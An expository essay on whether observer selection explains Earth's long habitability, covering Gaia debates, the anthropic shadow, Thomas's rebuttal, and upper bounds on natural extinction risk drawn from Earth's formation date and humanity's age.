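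Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, agrees that total resets would produce no trend towards stability, but thinks real biospheres keep enough of their past to show one. He compares this to a gas molecule bouncing through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The molecule soon escapes a small box but takes much longer to leave a large one, so it usually ends up in the large boxes although nothing pushes it there. The large boxes correspond to rich, productive biospheres, which can exist in many more combinations of species than poor ones.

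The dice analogy obscures a problem with memory. A die can only gain sides, but a store of genes preserves harmful inventions as well as helpful ones. Tyrrell lists the arrival of oxygen-producing photosynthesis as the trigger of an extreme glaciation. The simple account of sequential selection requires the freeze to remove its cause, but photosynthesis survived. Either the rest of the system adjusted or Earth was lucky.

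Lenton looks for the predicted trend in Earth's history. New kinds of metabolism appeared quickly at first and more slowly after about three billion years ago, and ordinary extinction rates have declined over roughly the last 540 million years. But snowball glaciations returned between about 720 and 635 million years ago, after life had had some three billion years to reach stability, and Lenton says it is unclear whether life or something else caused them. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) describes how critics count these glaciations as failures of regulation, while defenders reply that regulation has improved since. Earth's record fits Lenton's theory, but it also fits luck fairly well, because observer selection could explain the recent calm, as it could Waltham's steady sea temperatures.

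### Does observer selection explain too little?

Gaia's defenders often complain that observer selection is true but explains little. Arthur and Nicholson call the version of Gaia that rests on it "tautological", since lasting systems must have whatever it takes to last, and say that anthropic principles have "little if any predictive power". Lenton wants an account of how stabilizing properties developed. Boyle compares asking why Earth stayed habitable to asking "why do I always see roads when I go driving?" The answer is obvious, but it doesn't explain how Earth came to differ from a planet that became uninhabitable.

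This is a fair complaint if someone offers observer selection as a full account of Earth's climate, but Watson draws only a conclusion about evidence, and Arthur and Wilkinson concede the main point he needs for it. They regard the simplest form of selection by survival as little more than the anthropic principle, and unable to predict anything, but they still find it useful as a null model, a baseline for judging other theories. Similarly, the placebo group in a drug trial doesn't explain why anyone recovered, but researchers need it to tell how much the drug did.

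### The Gaian bottleneck

In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016), Chopra and Lineweaver predict the universe full of dead planets that Dawkins found implausible. They suggest that life may start easily on wet, rocky planets but usually dies out within about a billion years because of large impacts, loss of water to space, or runaway heating or freezing. Life lasts only in the rare cases where it quickly evolves the ability to regulate greenhouse gases and the planet's reflectivity.

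They don't expect the weathering thermostat to rescue young planets, because it needs rock exposed to the air. They cite an estimate that dry land covered only 2–3% of Earth's surface as late as 2.5 billion years ago. "Driverless cars do not stay on roads," they write. Their argument leaves out recent proposals, which Tyrrell mentions, that the important weathering happens on islands or on the sea floor. Sea-floor weathering would need no dry land.

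A bigger problem is their inference from Earth's survival to regulation by life. The rarer they assume regulation to be, the larger the share of survivors that may simply be lucky, as in the earlier calculation. To favour regulation, they need unregulated planets to survive even more rarely, and they assume this instability instead of measuring it.

Their hypothesis predicts that most old planets in habitable zones have atmospheres in chemical equilibrium, without the reactive mixtures that living things maintain, and that most fossils in the universe are of microbes. Finding living organisms on Mars with an origin separate from ours would count against the hypothesis, but finding extinct ones would not.

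### Testing the replies on other planets

Lenton has since made the proposed test of inhabited planets' ages more specific. If biospheres become more stable and productive over time, he expects detectable ones to be spread fairly evenly across all ages. If they don't, most should die young, and few should grow large enough to detect.

A falling death rate would not by itself confirm Lenton's theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all inhabited planets have a 50% risk of dying in each billion years and the other half a 5% risk. The average risk starts at 27.5%. After three billion years, most of the fragile planets have died and the average risk among the survivors is about 11%, although no planet has become safer. Stronger signs of life on older planets could arise the same way if small biospheres tend to die first. In Arthur and Nicholson's 2019 simulations, the average population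 of the surviving ecosystems rose even when no new species could evolve.

Measuring both the strength of the signs of life and the share of planets with life would be more informative than measuring either alone. If biospheres improve through memory, Arthur and Nicholson expect the signs to grow slowly stronger with age while the share stays constant. If weak biospheres are only dying off, the signs should get stronger while the share falls.

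The ages of planets are hard to measure, so Lenton also suggests looking at where inhabited planets lie. A star's habitable zone moves outwards as the star brightens, so its inner edge gets closer to a planet whose orbit doesn't change. Short-lived biospheres should be scattered evenly across the zone, while long-lived ones should cluster near the inner edge, and some might lie closer to the star, where a lifeless planet would already have overheated. A cluster near the edge could also form if life was slow to start, but that would not explain inhabited planets beyond the edge. Such planets would therefore be the best evidence that life keeps planets habitable, provided astronomers have calculated the edge correctly.

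Lineweaver doubts that such models can guide the search for life yet. *Planetary perturbations may strengthen Gaia* (van Deelen, 2024) reports that he called it "a stretch" to use a related model to choose promising planets, because astronomers cannot observe any of its parameters on planets around other stars. Lenton adds that the baseline for the age test depends partly on how easily life begins, which is also uncertain.

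## What past stability says about future catastrophe

Watson wrote in his 1999 paper that the biosphere's long survival "is no guide to its future life expectancy". Observers will look back on billions of habitable years whether the danger is small or large, and past luck does not make the next billion years safe.

If observer selection explains Earth's long habitability, life's survival through billions of years of eruptions, impacts and ice ages doesn't show that a natural catastrophe is unlikely to end it soon. This matters beyond climate because scientists also use Earth's past to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and giant eruptions.

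### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how survival could distort such estimates. The anthropic shadow is the absence from our past record of catastrophes that would have prevented our existence. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some stretch of the past, and Q the probability that our lineage would survive it. Survivors either had no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or had one and lived through it, with probability PQ. The share of survivors who find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

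PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Their example is an eruption like Toba's, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. The formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who took 9% for the true chance of an eruption would understate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly kill everyone.

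The shadow is strongest for events that were both severe and recent. It doesn't hide mild events, because they leave observers alive to find the traces. The impact that helped end the age of the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, which left time for humans to evolve. The same impact a million years ago might have left no one to study it. Ćirković and colleagues plotted Earth's known craters by age and size and found almost none that were both large and recent. They offer this as a possible example of the shadow, though such craters would also be scarce if large impacts were rare.

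Evidence from beyond Earth can help. The Moon preserves craters far better than Earth does, and an impact there would not have stopped humans from evolving. But scientists cannot date most lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from a bombardment about four billion years ago. Telescopes are more useful. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than 1 km across, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a resulting estimate of about 1 in 120,000 for the chance of an impact by an asteroid that size in the coming century. The equivalent for the stability of a living planet's climate would be the survey of inhabited planets that Lenton proposes, which nobody can yet carry out.

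### Survival is also evidence

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the shadow makes no difference to how we should estimate risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts the formula but argues that people draw the wrong lesson from it. The formula gives what survivors should expect to see if they already know P, but someone estimating a risk knows what they see and wants to find P.

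Suppose people have lived through 11 periods. An eruption may happen in each period, and they have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. Their records show one eruption. Is the true chance of an eruption 1/11 per period, which is the recorded rate, or 1/2, which is that rate multiplied by a correction factor of 5.5?

| Probability of | If the true chance is 1/2 | If the true chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
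| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Finding one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is 1/2 as if it is 1/11. But survival is about 280 times as likely if the true chance is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio people would get by counting the eruptions and ignoring how deadly they were.

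The two effects always cancel in this way. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

C(n,k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The deadliness of eruptions enters only through Qᵏ, which does not contain P and so cannot favour one value of P over another. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks at heads. If the dog happens to stay quiet throughout, you should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads.

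Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression, in different symbols, when they extend their model from one disaster to a series. They assume that P and Q start out independent, with every value of each equally likely. The estimate of P is then the usual one for a coin's chance of heads, so their extended model supports Thomas.

### One planet or many

The disagreement is about whether we may use the first row of the table. If we treat the existence of observers as given, we cannot use that row, which leaves odds of four to one in favour of the higher risk.

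Thomas defends the first row with an example. Jill lives on Mars, where nobody faces extinction, and studies the history of Earth. She could have found that everyone on Earth was dead, so their survival is evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth, so he could not have found that everyone there was dead. But he and Jill know the same facts about Earth's history. Thomas argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill of how rare deadly eruptions are.

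This is persuasive for a single planet that Jill did not choose for its survivors. Thomas himself shows why the choice matters, using the example of a man who studies ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. If the man went looking for centenarians, he can learn little about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, but he can learn a great deal if he picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them reached 100. Suppose that Jill searched billions of planets until she found one with people on it. She would probably have found one even if deadly eruptions were common, so she could learn little from its survival about how common they are.

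The rule Jack uses to reason about his own existence determines whether his position is like that of the Jill who searched. If Earth is the only planet with life, SSA and SIA both count survival as evidence, and there is no shadow. If a great many planets have the same risk, SIA still gives odds of 72 to 1 for the lower risk, because a lower risk would leave more people in Jack's position. SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have come through all 11 periods, survival gives Jack no evidence about the risk, so the odds remain four to one for the higher risk and the shadow returns. If the class also includes equal numbers of people from each earlier period, the odds are about 13 to 1 for the lower risk. Brewer and colleagues would reach much the same results as SSA.

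Thomas argues, without relying on SIA, that if you know a coin is fair, you should normally give heads a probability of one half, however many people will live as a result of the toss. Otherwise, everyday predictions would depend on guesses about future population. Other philosophers dispute this principle, as Thomas acknowledges, but it seems at least as reasonable as letting the risk of an eruption depend on who belongs in a reference class.

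The dispute is about risks that are the same on every planet. If some planets are safer than others, survivors tend to be the safer ones under both SSA and SIA. This is why planets that stayed habitable in one run of Tyrrell's simulation had a 39% chance of staying habitable in another. So Earth's long survival is some guide to its future, and Watson's statement is too strong unless nearly all planets face about the same risk.

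### Limits from Earth's date of birth

Some researchers have tried to set an upper limit on natural risk without relying on Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, began with evidence from other planets and stars. Physicists had considered whether high-energy collisions could create a small black hole or an exotic kind of matter that would consume a planet. This has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars that are more than ten billion years old.

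Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, would leave no such evidence. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another world before it reached their own. To limit this risk, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ the average time before a region is destroyed. The formation dates that observers find are then distributed in proportion to

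f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would find that their planet formed as late as Earth did. This gives a lower limit on τ of 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99%, and 2.5 billion at 95%. Thomas argues that we should also count Earth's survival as evidence, which raises the 95% limit to about 4.5 billion years.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that the method does not work for most catastrophes. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that formed early, and its formation date gives no information about the risk. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date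 mainly for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before it had any planets.

Kent's objection also means that this method cannot answer Watson's question. A planet's climate can fail only after the planet forms, so we cannot infer how often climates fail from the date of Earth's formation. Earth's neighbours offer little reassurance either, since Mars seems to have lost its surface water.

### Limits from the age of our species

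Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the much shorter history of *Homo sapiens*. If natural causes give humanity a constant probability μ of extinction each year, the probability of surviving for t years is about

e^(−μt)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard any higher risk as almost certainly ruled out. They also give a more modest limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, at which the chance would be one in ten. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, so the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

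These figures show how well each level of risk fits the record. They are not the probability that the risk is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what we believed beforehand.

A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case its scientists would always find a long history behind them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this delay. In the simplest, the ability to do science depends on one chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. Even if this event is extremely improbable, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, because when extinction is common, the few species that develop science do so quickly. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, their scientists would usually find that their species had existed for about 1,000 years, but our scientists find that humans have existed for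 200,000 years.

The long record becomes uninformative only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Given such variation, we cannot rule out that some human population could have developed science much sooner.

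Their limits also agree with other evidence. Even the highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is well below the limits based on 200,000 years. They also question whether Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as Ćirković and colleagues suggested it might have. People in South Africa did well before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash around that time. If humans were never close to extinction, Toba is a poor example of a catastrophe we had only a 10% chance of surviving.

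The argument about early observers is weaker for a whole planet than for our species. A nearly fixed delay seems implausible for the last 200,000 years, but it could be realistic for Earth's first four billion years if observers had to wait for oxygen, as Mills and colleagues suggest. Selection is less likely to have distorted the history of our species than the history of life, though our species' history is much shorter.

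### How large could the natural risk be?

Even if Earth has been very lucky, the risk in any one century may be tiny. As an illustration, suppose that a constant hazard h per century gave Earth only a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying habitable for 3 billion years, which is 30 million centuries. Then

e^(−30,000,000h) = 0.0001

and h is about 3 in 10 million. If Earth's chance had been one in a billion, h would still be only about 7 in 10 million. By contrast, a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per century would make survival so improbable, at roughly 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰⁰, that we would not expect a single lucky planet in the observable universe. Observer selection could hide a hazard that large only if the whole universe is unimaginably bigger than the part we can see.

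Even a risk of 3 in 10 million per century adds up over geological time, leaving Earth only about a 5% chance of staying habitable for another billion years. So Watson's warning could matter greatly for the distant future, but it gives little reason to expect Earth to become uninhabitable from natural causes this century.

Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification. If the climate drifts, the risk depends on how close Earth is to becoming uninhabitable, and the brightening Sun will eventually raise that risk whatever happened in the past.

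### New disturbances

None of these limits covers dangers that did not exist during the period the record covers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply theirs only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the extinction risk that year would, by his estimate, have been at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the most cautious limit Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set on natural risk.

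Particle accelerators are an exception, because cosmic rays produce similar collisions naturally, often at much higher energies. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that any disaster accelerators could cause would happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often, and concluded that the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year. Kent replied that under more cautious assumptions the ratio might be only ten. He also questioned whether one in a trillion is acceptable when the loss would include every future generation.

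Human activity can also make old hazards more dangerous. Travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that limits based on the history of *Homo* do not account for the fragility of modern civilization. Early humans did not depend on power grids or international trade in food.

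For the climate, the speed of a disturbance matters as well as its size. The stabilizing feedback that Arnscheidt and Rothman found works over thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, so it could not cancel a rise in carbon dioxide within a few centuries. Fast positive feedbacks might make such a rise worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a model in which low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, adding 8 °C of warming, although its developers say large uncertainties remain. Some scholars judge the direct risk of human extinction from climate change to be very low, while others argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. The length of Earth's habitable past cannot settle that disagreement, because it does not show how the climate responds to a disturbance of this size and speed.
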